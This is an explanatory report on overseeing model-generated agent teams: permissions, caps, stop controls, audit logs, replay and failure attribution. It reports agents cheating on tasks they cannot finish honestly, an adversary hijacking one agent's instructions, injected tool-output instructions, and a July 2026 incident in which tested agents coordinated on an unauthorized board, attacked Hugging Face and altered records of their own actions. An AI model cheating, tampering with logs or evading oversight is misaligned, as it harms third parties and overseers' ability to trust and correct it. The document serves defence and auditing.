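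An auditing agent flagged 5 of the 117 runs for cheating. None of the five gained a higher test score, because the generator could not reach the test answers in the other container. To check the auditor, the researchers ran eight more trials without the model access the new agent needed, making an honest solution very hard. Seven broke the rules, and a human reviewer agreed with the auditor about all eight.

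Eight trials is a small sample, but the gap between 4% and 88% suggests that generators are most likely to cheat when they can't finish the task honestly. At the complaint company, that could happen if the ledger is offline and the generator is still scored on closing complaints. The engineers should let the generator report without penalty that it can't finish, and keep the scoring program where neither the generator nor its teams can change it.

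### A designer and an adversary

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, put safety into the score. Their method adds an opponent to a search based on AFlow's:

1. A designer model proposes a team, including its agents, its tools and who can talk to whom.
2. An adversary model takes over one agent by replacing its instructions with harmful ones. It can't change the tools or the connections. It tries 25 attacks on each design and learns from the strongest.
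3. Judge models rate the quality of the team's normal work and its safety under attack, each from 1 to 5.
4. The designer studies the five strongest attacks and revises the team.

At the end, the program keeps the design with the highest total:

score = quality without an attack + η × safety under the strongest attacks

The weight η sets how much safety counts, and was 1 in these experiments. The setup is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. This fits because an attacker can study a design the company is already using.

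| Safety score, 1 to 5 | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The starting designs already restricted each agent's tools, but one bad agent could still do great damage with the tools it had. MaMa's designs often required one agent to request an action, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. The quality of normal work under these designs stayed about the same or rose. This division of work resembles the complaint company's old team, in which no single agent could both read a file and send an email.

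Nöther and colleagues also ran the search without the adversary, scoring designs only on quality, and the resulting designs were clearly less safe. This is better evidence that the choice of score matters than the AFlow result is, because most of the method stayed the same.

The new designs were still vulnerable to attack. An adversary aiming at one particular harmful action succeeded 25% of the time against the code-writing team, down from 47%, and 17% of the time in travel planning, down from 56%. Against harmful instructions hidden in tool output, MaMa's code-writing team did hardly better than the starting design (9.7% against 10.3%), and a simple defence that marks such text as data did slightly better than both. With three bad agents in the search instead of one, the personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

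Each candidate design needs 25 runs under attack in addition to its normal runs. This is practical for a design that a company will freeze and reuse, but hardly practical if the company builds a new team for each of 10,000 complaints a month.

### An isolated environment

A good search makes a safe design more likely but can't guarantee one, so the remaining protection has to come from software that the generator can't edit.

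An isolated environment contains only the files and network connections that the task needs. If a generated program deletes everything it can reach, the engineers discard the environment and start another. Isolation takes some setup and adds a short delay to each run, and engineers have to copy in the right data. For example, they should give the complaint team a copy of the customer's statements, not access to the folder where the company keeps the originals.

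Isolation worked in the Meta-Agent Challenge because the generators had no legitimate need for the test answers. The complaint team, however, needs customer records and has to send email, so the engineers must open a connection for each. Isolation can't prevent an agent from misusing those connections.

### Permissions that people set

People can write permissions in advance for a few types of agent, though not for individual agents that don't exist yet. For example, a reader may open one customer's record, a drafter has no tools, and a sender may email only the address on file. The generator decides how many agents of each type to use and writes their prompts, and the surrounding program gives each agent only the tools of its type.

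Claude Code allows much of this. A file can define a type of subagent and list its tools, and a session can limit which types the main agent can start. According to Anthropic, this limit applies only to the main agent, so a company that relies on it should also stop subagents from starting other agents. Whoever writes the tool lists also has to consider everything each tool can do, because an agent with no editing tools can still change files if it can run commands.

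*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that builds such limits into the program running the agents. A person grants permissions to the first agent. Whenever an agent starts another, the program checks that the new one gets no more permissions than its parent has. The researchers wrote the program in Lean, a language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs, and proved that this check holds for the whole tree of agents. If text from outside changes what an agent asks to do, the program therefore still applies the same limits.

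A new agent can satisfy that rule and still have far more access than it needs. If the orchestrator can both open records and send email, every agent it starts may be able to do both. Eisenach and colleagues deal with this through a separate design rule that bars a process with access to private data from sending that data out. Under such a rule, the generator could not have created the case resolver.

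Fixed types reduce flexibility somewhat, since the generator can't use a new kind of specialist until a person has defined it. They also don't prevent honest mistakes. A reader agent with access to one record can still summarize it wrongly, and a sender agent with one permitted address can still send that customer a wrong amount.

### Caps on agents, depth, time and money

A cap on agents limits how many may run at once or in total, and a cap on depth limits how many layers of agents can build up as agents start other agents. Claude Code's defaults show why a company may need several caps. For ordinary subagents, the program allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 agents at a time, but it doesn't limit the total over a session. Those defaults would allow 1,110 agents over a long enough session, as long as no more than 20 ran at once. Workflow scripts do have a limit on the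 total, the 1,000 agents per run mentioned earlier.

An overseer should also check whether a threshold stops a run or only triggers a warning. Claude Code displays a notice when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but Anthropic describes the notice as advisory, and the run continues.

Total spending is harder to cap if each agent has its own allowance, because each new agent adds another allowance. In *L3M*, an agent lends part of its budget to the agents it starts. Suppose the orchestrator has £5 for a complaint and lends £1 each to four helpers. Any agents a helper starts share its £1, so the whole team can't spend more than £5. Eisenach and colleagues have proved that this limit holds for a single round of loans, but later loans and repayments need a further proof.

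Any cap will sometimes cut off good work. If the company allows ten agents and a customer has twelve months of faulty statements, the team may check only ten months and then write a letter as if it had checked all twelve. The program therefore has to report when it reaches the limit. Claude Code does this in one case. It rejects a list of more than 4,096 items with an error because, Anthropic explains, silently shortening the list would leave work undone without the script detecting it.

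Time limits can waste even more. Several of the zero scores in the Meta-Agent Challenge came from agents that hadn't saved their partial answers when time ran out. The generators rarely kept track of the time they had left, so it is safer to have the surrounding program save each result as it arrives than to count on them to plan for a deadline.

Caps leave small harms uncovered. One agent with one tool call can send a customer's statements to the wrong person, well within any budget.

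### Human approval for irreversible actions

A person can't approve every action, so the company has to decide which ones matter most. Eisenach and colleagues sort actions by whether the program can undo them. An agent doesn't need approval to read files, make edits that the program has recorded, or take other actions whose scope was limited in advance. Anything else goes to a reviewer, a second model with no tools. The two models first look for a reversible way to do the same job. If they don't find one, a person reads a description of the action's effect, instead of the raw command, and decides.

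By this test, the complaint team could look up records and write drafts freely, but paying a refund and emailing a customer are irreversible. The team handles 10,000 emails a month, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them. The company could have a person approve each large refund and hold all other emails for an hour before sending them. Emails can still be cancelled during that hour, so the delay provides most of the protection without a person reading every one, though every customer waits an hour longer.

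Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on this subject, argue that a program should check each action when an agent attempts it, rather than grant the agent broad trust at the start. That would catch an agent whose instructions changed halfway through. They also list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. If a £19 refund needs no approval, an agent might issue five hundred more without anyone approving the total.

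### A stop that reaches every agent

Closing the window where a team was started may not stop the team. Stopping it requires also stopping the agents that other agents started, and any commands those agents have left running. In *L3M*, retiring an agent also retires every agent below it, deepest first. The program deletes each agent's permissions, so nothing can act under its name afterwards.

Claude Code's controls have limits that an overseer should learn before an emergency. A stopped workflow stays on the list while any of its agents' processes are still running, and the user can send the stop again. Switching off the workflow feature doesn't stop a run in progress.

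Stopping a team can leave work half done, such as a refund paid but not recorded, and restarting it can repeat work. When a user relaunches a stopped workflow, Claude Code reuses the results of finished agents, up to the first agent that failed or whose prompt has changed. It starts over any agent that was still running, so an agent that had emailed the customer but not yet reported back could email her again. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their system has the same problem after a crash, because it carries out an action and records the result in separate steps. The complaint company can reduce the risk by giving each letter a number and having the email program block any number it has already sent.

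Stopping an agent team can't recall an email it has already sent, so a stop control is a poor substitute for permissions and approval. The company still needs one for failures that permissions and approval didn't prevent.

### Which limits a fixed team needs

| Limit | Fixed team of three | Team that a model designs or extends |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Needed if an agent can run code or commands | Needed for the same reason, and for any generated program that can itself reach files or the network |
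| Permissions | Needed; engineers set them once for each agent | Needed; engineers set them for each type of agent |
| Caps on agents and depth | Unnecessary if no agent can start another | Needed |
| Caps on time and money | Needed, because the drafter and reviewer could keep exchanging drafts | Needed |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Needed | Needed |
| A stop | Needed for three known agents | Needed for agents that may not have existed a minute earlier |

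Most of the protection is therefore worth building even for a company that never uses a generator, since a fixed team can also email the wrong person. For a generated team, engineers mainly have to add definitions of the agent types, a cap on growth and a way to stop every agent. To stop them all, the program needs a current list of the running agents and which agent started each one. Engineers can write that list in advance for the team of three, but for a growing team the program has to update it each time an agent starts.

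## Recording who was on the team and what each agent did

A stop control needs a list of running agents. If the program saves that list, it is also the start of an audit record. A program that uses the list only to stop agents can discard it when the last agent finishes, and after that nobody can look up who was on the team.

### What a version number leaves out

For the fixed team of three, the log of each complaint can open with a single line, such as "complaint team, version 14". The engineers keep a description of version 14 on file, so an auditor can look up all three agents' prompts, tools and permissions. The same description covers all 10,000 complaints in a month, so after that line each log only has to record what the agents did.

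This works only if the number changes whenever the design does. If an engineer rewords the drafter's prompt without changing the number, two different teams will have the same number. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no established practices for versioning agents or for detecting when their behaviour drifts.

For a generated team, "generator, version 14" identifies what wrote the design but not what the design was. An auditor can't recover the design by giving the generator the same complaint, because the generator may write a different design. The program therefore has to save a composition record for every run, listing which agents existed, what instructions and permissions each agent had, and what started each agent.

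A company that freezes a generated script can go back to using version numbers for most of this record. But a frozen script may still start one checker for each faulty statement, so the record also has to include how many checkers each run used.

### What goes into a composition record

Suppose a customer who has had a year of faulty statements receives a reply containing another customer's address. Each field of the record helps with a different part of the inquiry into the error.

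| Field | What the program saves | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Its model, exact version and instructions | Whether a recent update led to this kind of team |
| Request | The complaint, and the account or program that submitted it | Whether text in the complaint asked for an unusual agent |
| Script | The whole program and its hash | Whether the team ran the design that passed the checks |
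| Identifier | A code that belongs to one agent only | Which of twelve checkers opened the wrong file |
| Role text | The full prompt | Whether the drafter had instructions to leave out addresses |
| Model | Name and version, with the time of any change | Whether one agent ran on a weaker model |
| Tools and permissions | What the surrounding program allowed | Whether the drafter could have sent the email itself |
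| Parent | The identifier of whatever started the agent | Which agent asked for an extra helper |
| Start and end | The times | Whether the reviewer had finished before the email went out |
| Messages and shared files | Sender, recipient, content and time | Which agent first wrote down the wrong address |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. The program that checks a design can store the hash of the design's script, and the program that runs the team can calculate the hash again. If the two codes differ, the script has changed since it passed the check.

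Permissions are the easiest field to get wrong, because the script may not contain them. A log of the calls that create Kimi's subagents would omit the subagents' permissions, and in Claude Code permissions depend partly on the user's session. The recording program has to save each agent's permissions when the agent starts and again if they change.

The program that starts the agents should write the record, not the generator. The generator's account of its team is model output, so it may leave out an agent or describe a permission that the program never enforced.

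### Why a role name can't identify an agent

The twelve checkers on the customer's statements might all be named "statement checker". If the log contains the line "statement checker: no error found", an auditor can't tell which of the twelve wrote it or which month it covers.

An agent can also change names, and two agents can share one. Dochkina's agents picked a new role for each task, so one agent could be a "refund analyst" on one task and a "compliance reviewer" on the next. If a checker crashes and the program starts a replacement with the same name and prompt, the two are separate agents, because they will have read different text by the time something goes wrong.

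The program should therefore give each agent a code when the agent starts, such as "complaint 58213, agent 7", and never reuse it. The program should also attach the code to each action, because an agent that signs its own messages can enter the wrong code by mistake or another agent's code on purpose. The agent's name is still worth recording next to the code, since people find "statement checker" easier to read than a number.

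### Five conditions for an audit

The composition record covers who was on the team, but an audit also depends on the rest of the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a log has to meet and two measures for each. It starts from a case much like the complaint company's, in which an agent reads customer records, contacts an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have.

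| Condition | The auditor's question | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log | Average share of the necessary details that each logged action keeps |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the log | Amount of work in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the team keep the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle | Time from a breach until the log can reveal it |
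| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain that the log preserves |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the whole log |

Relevant actions are the ones that a company's rules might concern, such as tool calls, database look-ups, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose the team working on the year of faulty statements takes 40 of them and all 40 appear in the log. Action coverage is then 40/40 = 1. But for ten look-ups the log contains only half the necessary details, perhaps the time and the agent but not the file it opened or the data it got back. The second measure, record fidelity, falls below 1:

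record fidelity = (30 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.875

Those ten look-ups may well be the ones that matter, because an auditor looking for a stray address needs to know which files the agents opened.

Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened between the actions. In one version of Nian and colleagues' example, the agent first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. A log with only the look-up and the final email would make this look like one clean attempt, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

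The first measure divides a run into stretches of work that each belong to one phase. If the complaint team reads, drafts, reviews, redrafts, reviews again and sends, the run has six stretches. A log that omits the first review and the redrafting records four of them, so its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. The second measure adds up the steps or the time in the missing stretches, because a log with a coverage of 0.9 could be missing one step or a thousand.

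An auditor also can't always tell whether a phase was skipped or just not recorded. If the log contains no review, the reviewer may have been skipped or the log may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they leave the problem open.

A company sets seven thresholds, one for the first measure of each of the five conditions and one each for record fidelity and the amount of missing work. A run counts as auditable if it meets all of them. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, and they haven't yet used the method for a complete audit of a working system. Their argument that five conditions are enough is informal. The framework is still useful as a list of ways a long, detailed log can fail.

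### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

The conditions apply to rules that a program can check, such as one requiring a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. When a program checks a log against such a rule, it can find that the team kept the rule, that the team broke it, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues call the last result undecidable, and more computing power doesn't resolve it.

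They prove that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from every entry that could bear on it, however many events the log contains. The proof takes only a few lines because, by their definition, a program can decide a rule only when the log supplies every field the rule needs. They say the result isn't deep, but it matters in practice because engineers choose the fields before the first run, and a bad choice affects every run afterwards.

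The complaint company's rule is that no agent may have both access to customer records and permission to send email. Suppose its log contains every prompt, look-up, draft and email for a month, but no permissions. On one complaint, agent 3 opened the customer's file and agent 5 sent the reply. Different agents did the two tasks, as in the old team, but the log doesn't show whether agent 3 also had permission to send email and never used it. For the fixed team, the auditor could have looked up the permissions in version 14, but a generated team's permissions may not be recorded anywhere else.

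The logged actions can sometimes expose a breach anyway. If agent 3 had opened the file and also sent the email, it would have needed both permissions. But the actions can't prove that the team kept the rule, which is usually what a company has to show. Because the rule applies to every agent, missing permissions for a single helper can be enough to prevent that proof.

If the company has four rules and only this one needs the permissions field, an overseer can use the log to check three of the four, which gives a score of 0.75. The score would be the same if the one rule they couldn't check were a much less important limit on team size. An overseer therefore needs to see which rules can't be checked as well as the score.

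Some rules cannot be checked from the recorded fields alone, even when every field is present. For example, checking the rule "The reply must not reveal anything about another customer" depends on the meaning of the text, so a person or another model has to read the reply. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules about structure and treat rules about meaning as an open problem.

### Tracing an action back to whoever started it

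The parent field matters most when an auditor asks who was responsible. A full chain runs from the agent that acted, through the agent or program that started it, to the person or service that made the original request. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log preserves the full chain.

Of the team's 40 actions, suppose 12 came from helpers whose parents the program didn't record:

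attribution completeness = (40 − 12) / 40 = 0.70

All 40 actions are in the log, so action coverage is still 1, but for 12 of them the auditor can't find out who started the agent. If each full chain has three links and the log has only the first link for those 12, the average chain length is (28 × 3 + 12 × 1) / 40 = 2.4.

This gap would do little harm in a fixed team, because the design shows which program starts each agent, so an auditor can fill in the missing links. In a generated team, an agent's parent may not be recorded anywhere else, particularly if another agent started it partway through the run.

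Even a complete chain of parents doesn't show how a mistake spread. Suppose an orchestrator started the reader, the drafter and the reviewer. The reader put the wrong address in its summary, the drafter copied it, and the reviewer let it through. All three have the same parent, so the auditor has to follow the messages between them to find the source of the error. For cases like this, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network that shows which agents' outputs influenced which others.

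### Protecting the record from changes

None of this is worth much if someone can rewrite the log. Nian and colleagues grade its protection on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- **Level 1:** the program can add entries, but nobody can delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** each entry is linked by a hash to the one before it, so a change to entry 20 no longer matches the hash stored in entry 21.
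- **Level 3:** the entries, or batches of them, also have a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and outsiders can check it without relying on the company's own system.

Someone who controls the whole file containing a hash chain can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Storing the latest hash somewhere else from time to time makes this detectable. If the company signs Monday's log on Friday, the signature can show that nobody changed the log after Friday, but not whether anyone changed it before then. A signature also doesn't make an entry true, so a log with the wrong permissions can still have a valid signature.

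Checking and recording each tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that some of them built, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed and hash-chained record. They report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the 40 actions in the example would be delayed by about a third of a second in total, while a single response from a model takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

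Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the complaint company would have 4,800 wrongly flagged calls a month if it handled 10,000 complaints with 40 calls each. It could avoid this problem by using such a program to block only a few dangerous calls and just record the rest.

For generated teams, the larger weakness is that Aegis records the agent that made the call and the session it belonged to, but only part of the chain behind them. A company could therefore have a perfectly signed log that still lacks the 12 missing parents.

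Nian and colleagues think most agent software still needs work. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Such a tool can run a command nobody intended, and an auditor can't put much trust in its records.

The count provides little direct evidence about auditability, because the scan looked for security holes. A project could fix all 617 without recording a single parent. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions, so the share may be different for the six projects, but the raw total should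 still be read with some caution. The researchers built both the scanner and Aegis.

An OpenClaw add-on contained an instruction to change a memory file that influences how the agent behaves in later sessions. Even a fixed team with a file like that can behave differently under the same version number, so its log should include the file's contents or hash at the start of each run.

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with their systems. It has one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth on what happens if logs are missing. Their work on identifying which agent wrote a text, using only the text itself, partly answers the sixth. Anyone filling in the card for Aegis would have to disclose, in the answer on responsibility, that the chain is only partial.

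### Shared formats and visible messages

An auditor may have to combine logs from several suppliers, which is much easier if the logs use the same fields. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that engineers use to trace ordinary software, is a good starting point. It records work as "spans", and each span can include the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the agent and the model.

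A common format doesn't determine what a company has to record or how well it has to protect the log. Engineers looking for slow or faulty software often keep traces of only a sample of runs, which is sensible for their purpose, but an auditor may need the trace for a single complaint that the sample left out.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts a draft format for agents' audit trails. IETF drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them, so a company can't assume that its suppliers will follow this one.

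Two other open standards help agents connect. The Model Context Protocol links them to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets them exchange information across different companies' platforms. Beheshti and colleagues point out that neither is enough on its own to provide evidence that a team followed the rules. Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem how to preserve a full chain of responsibility when agents run on frameworks that don't share a format.

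Some products put the agents' messages in one place. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its programming tool Antigravity, describes named agents that split up a task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. If the complaint company's agents used a board like this, the overseer could easily see that the drafter had asked a checker for an address and that the checker had replied with the wrong one.

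The board would still be only part of the record, because it might not include permissions, files that agents changed without mentioning them, or the text each agent had read before it posted.

### When there are millions of messages

An overseer can read a small team's messages, but some teams are now far too large for that. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question, open for about 90 years, of whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens.

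An auditor who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million messages would need 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. The messages were probably a small part of what the agents wrote, because they produced about 48,000 tokens of output for every message.

Storing all this is much easier than reading it. At roughly four characters per token, 130 billion tokens take up about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, though the text the agents read would add to that. The composition record is far smaller than the messages because it needs only a full entry for each agent and further entries when something changes.

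During this run, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them an earlier result to build on. It switched agents to a newer version of the model when one became available. It also used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. A record that described each agent only at its start would list the wrong problem, model or instructions for much of the run, so each change needs its own entry with a time.

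A poor record would do little harm to the proof itself, because the agents' argument is also written in the proof-checking language Lean, and the check doesn't depend on how 10,000 agents arrived at it. An email to a customer has no equivalent check. Even if the amount in the email is right, people can only tell from the log whether the agents opened someone else's file while preparing it.

The record did matter for a question of credit. OpenAI had begun its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about work on a related problem by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI later offered to show the pair all of its prompts. Prompts can show what the agents were given at the start, but not everything that had shaped the model. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It thought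 it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The complaint company has the same volume problem on a smaller scale. With 40 relevant actions per complaint, its log grows by 400,000 entries a month, whether the team is fixed or generated. A program can check every entry against the written rules. When a customer reports a bad email, the auditor can start from the agent that sent it, trace the parents and messages back, and read perhaps a few dozen entries. This works only if the identifiers are reliable, and a missing parent is harder to work around as the log grows.

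A detailed log also creates a second store of private data. If it contains every statement an agent opened, anyone who can read the log can read the customers' statements. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with rules against keeping more personal data than necessary, and suggest redaction, encryption and storing hashes in place of content. The complaint company could leave each statement in its records system and log only a reference and a hash. An auditor could then confirm which version the agent had read, as long as the original still existed.

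### A structure that no design contains

Agents can also form a structure that no person or generator designed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated on a message board that the company had not authorized. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' role until July 20, the day after an internal alert.

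One agent in this group named itself PHASEONE[BIG] and often assigned work to the others, although no design had put it in charge. A list of each agent's parent and assigned role wouldn't have revealed the group. To detect such a structure, a company has to record every place where one agent can leave text for another, including places that nobody intended for messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the board came back after a wipe, so a company also has to keep recording.

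The outside reconstruction, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was the work of two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Forlini adds that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning the models wrote as they worked. With that reasoning, METR could examine why agents had joined the attack, which a list of tool calls alone might not have shown.

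The agents had also altered records of their own actions. A signed log protects against this only if the agents can access neither the signing key nor the program that writes the entries.

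## Replaying a run and finding the cause of a failure

With a complete log, an auditor can see that the reader put another customer's address in its summary, that the drafter copied it and that the reviewer let it through. She still can't tell whether the same team would do this again, or which change would have prevented it. To find out, engineers have to rerun all or part of the team's work, and what they learn depends on how much of the first run they reuse.

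### Repeating, rerunning and replaying

Engineers can repeat the task by giving the generator the same complaint, but it may design a different team and never recreate the one that sent the bad letter. Repeating the task therefore shows how the company's whole system handles such a complaint and reveals little about that team.

If the company saved the script, engineers can rerun the design instead. The same agents start with the same prompts but redo the work from scratch. If 12 of 20 reruns put a wrong address in the letter, the design often fails on this complaint. If none does, the failure is probably rare, unless something, such as the customer's file, has changed since the original run.

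They can also replay the run from saved results. The program runs the script again, but each time the script starts an agent, the program returns that agent's saved result instead of running a model. If the replay produces the same letter, the script and the saved results are enough to account for it; otherwise, something that affected the letter is missing from the record. A replay can't show why the reader picked the wrong address, or how likely that mistake was, because it doesn't run the reader again.

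Repeating a task with a fixed team also reruns the team's design. If a company discards the script for a generated team, it can repeat the task but can't rerun the design. When an orchestrator builds a team during the work, there is no script to save, so a rerun may produce a different team. Only replaying the orchestrator's saved decisions recreates the original team.

### How Claude Code relaunches a workflow

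Claude Code combines replaying and rerunning, mainly so that users can resume a stopped workflow without repeating finished work. Anthropic's documentation explains the rules in unusual detail.

A replay works only if the script starts the same agents in the same order. A script that read the clock might skip a second check after five o'clock, and one that drew random numbers might check the statements in a new order. Claude Code therefore raises an error if a script tries to do either. An engineer who needs a date can pass it in as input and use the same date on the next launch.

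A relaunch reuses saved results only up to the first agent that failed or has a changed prompt. That agent runs again, and so does every agent that starts after it, including any that had already finished. A prompt can change because someone edited the script or because an earlier agent returned something different.

In the documentation's example, a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails. The relaunch returns A's saved result and runs B, C and D again. In a second version of the example, someone swaps B and C in the script. C's prompt comes second and doesn't match the prompt saved in that position, so Claude Code again keeps only A's result and runs the other three.

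Suppose each of these agents checks the customer's statements for one quarter of the year. On the first run, C finds a £40 overcharge and B crashes. After the relaunch, C runs again and may miss the overcharge. An auditor who finds C's first report in the log could easily assume that the drafter had read it. The log therefore has to show which attempt supplied each result the drafter read.

Relaunching an agent doesn't restore its environment either. If an agent produces no output for too long, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times, but doesn't undo the changes that earlier attempts made to files. The new attempt can therefore start with different file contents.

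The saved results also belong to one session. A user who resumes that session can still use them, but in a new session Claude starts the workflow as a new run. If Claude Code looks for an earlier run's results and can't find them, it reports an error instead of starting again, which helps an auditor avoid mistaking a new run for a replay. A company that wants to replay the run behind a complaint months later should keep its own copies of the results.

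### Naming the agent and the step

Engineers can't test every possible change, so they need a likely cause to test first. Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, usually the earliest error that led to the failure. A person can do this for a short log, but researchers have tried using language models for long ones.

The benchmark Who&When, published in 2025, set the usual form of the task, which is to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. Experts marked both in 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from teams that an algorithm put together and 58 from teams that people designed. The researchers compared three ways of using a model to find these: giving it the whole log at once, having it check one step at a time, or having it repeatedly choose the half of the remaining log that seemed to contain the error.

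Du and Chen report in *Audita* (2026) that the best of these methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the benchmark's original step accuracy as 25.5% for algorithm-generated teams and 8.8% for hand-crafted ones. These two figures average about 20% over all the logs, so they seem to come from more favourable settings than the 14.2%.

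The logs from generated teams are much shorter than those from fixed ones, so these results don't show on their own that generated teams are easier to audit. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports an average length of 8.7 steps for the algorithm-generated teams and 51.6 for the hand-crafted ones. A random guess would find the right step about once in nine tries in the first set and once in fifty in the second. Relative to guessing, the models did better on the hand-crafted teams.

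Accuracy at naming the agent responsible for a failure also suggests that log length matters more than who designed the team. When Luo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read each log all at once, it named the right agent in 60.3% of both the algorithm-generated and the hand-crafted logs. It found the right step in 23.8% of the algorithm-generated logs and 3.4% of the hand-crafted ones.

The position of the error is another confounder. Always naming the first step as the error is correct for 16% of the algorithm-generated logs, and always naming the last step is correct for 12% of the hand-crafted ones. The original 8.8% was worse than guessing a fixed position without reading the log. The teams also divided their work differently, so results on Who&When can't show which kind of team is easier to audit.

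### The best results of 2026

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods and compared them with their own, CoLFA. They tested six of the methods, including these four, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model they used.

| Method | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 67.5% | 39.7% | 62.1% | 3.4% |
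| A2P | 65.9% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 29.3% |
| RAFFLES | 65.1% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.2% |
| CoLFA | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |

Over all 184 logs, CoLFA identified the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the right step in 46.2%, or 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. This is a large improvement on 2025 results, but the best method still identifies the wrong step in more than half of cases. Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each task, which an auditor may not have.

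CoLFA works backwards from the team's final result. It follows handovers between agents and recurring details, such as a figure or an identifier, to find the steps that contributed. The model then reads those steps in full and gets only a brief overview of the rest. When DeepSeek read every step in full instead, its step accuracy fell from 44.6% to 37.0%. However, CoLFA can't identify a step it didn't select, and it may miss the right one if the log lacks the handover.

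Longer logs are still much harder. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in 22% to 24% of cases and came within five steps in 33% to 36%. The models were not given the correct answers in this test.

Methods for finding the step that caused a failure score far higher when researchers caused the failure on purpose. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found the exact step in 90.9% of the deliberate failures in the benchmark Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant.

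*Who&When Pro* describes how its builders made 12,326 failures by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) adds that they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. The labels are unusually reliable because the builders know which error they inserted. But planted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. The classifier still found 86.8% of them when Duan and colleagues masked the content words, which suggests that it relied heavily on the form of the steps. The data also contained background information that revealed where the builders had inserted each error, which *BLADE* (2026) describes removing.

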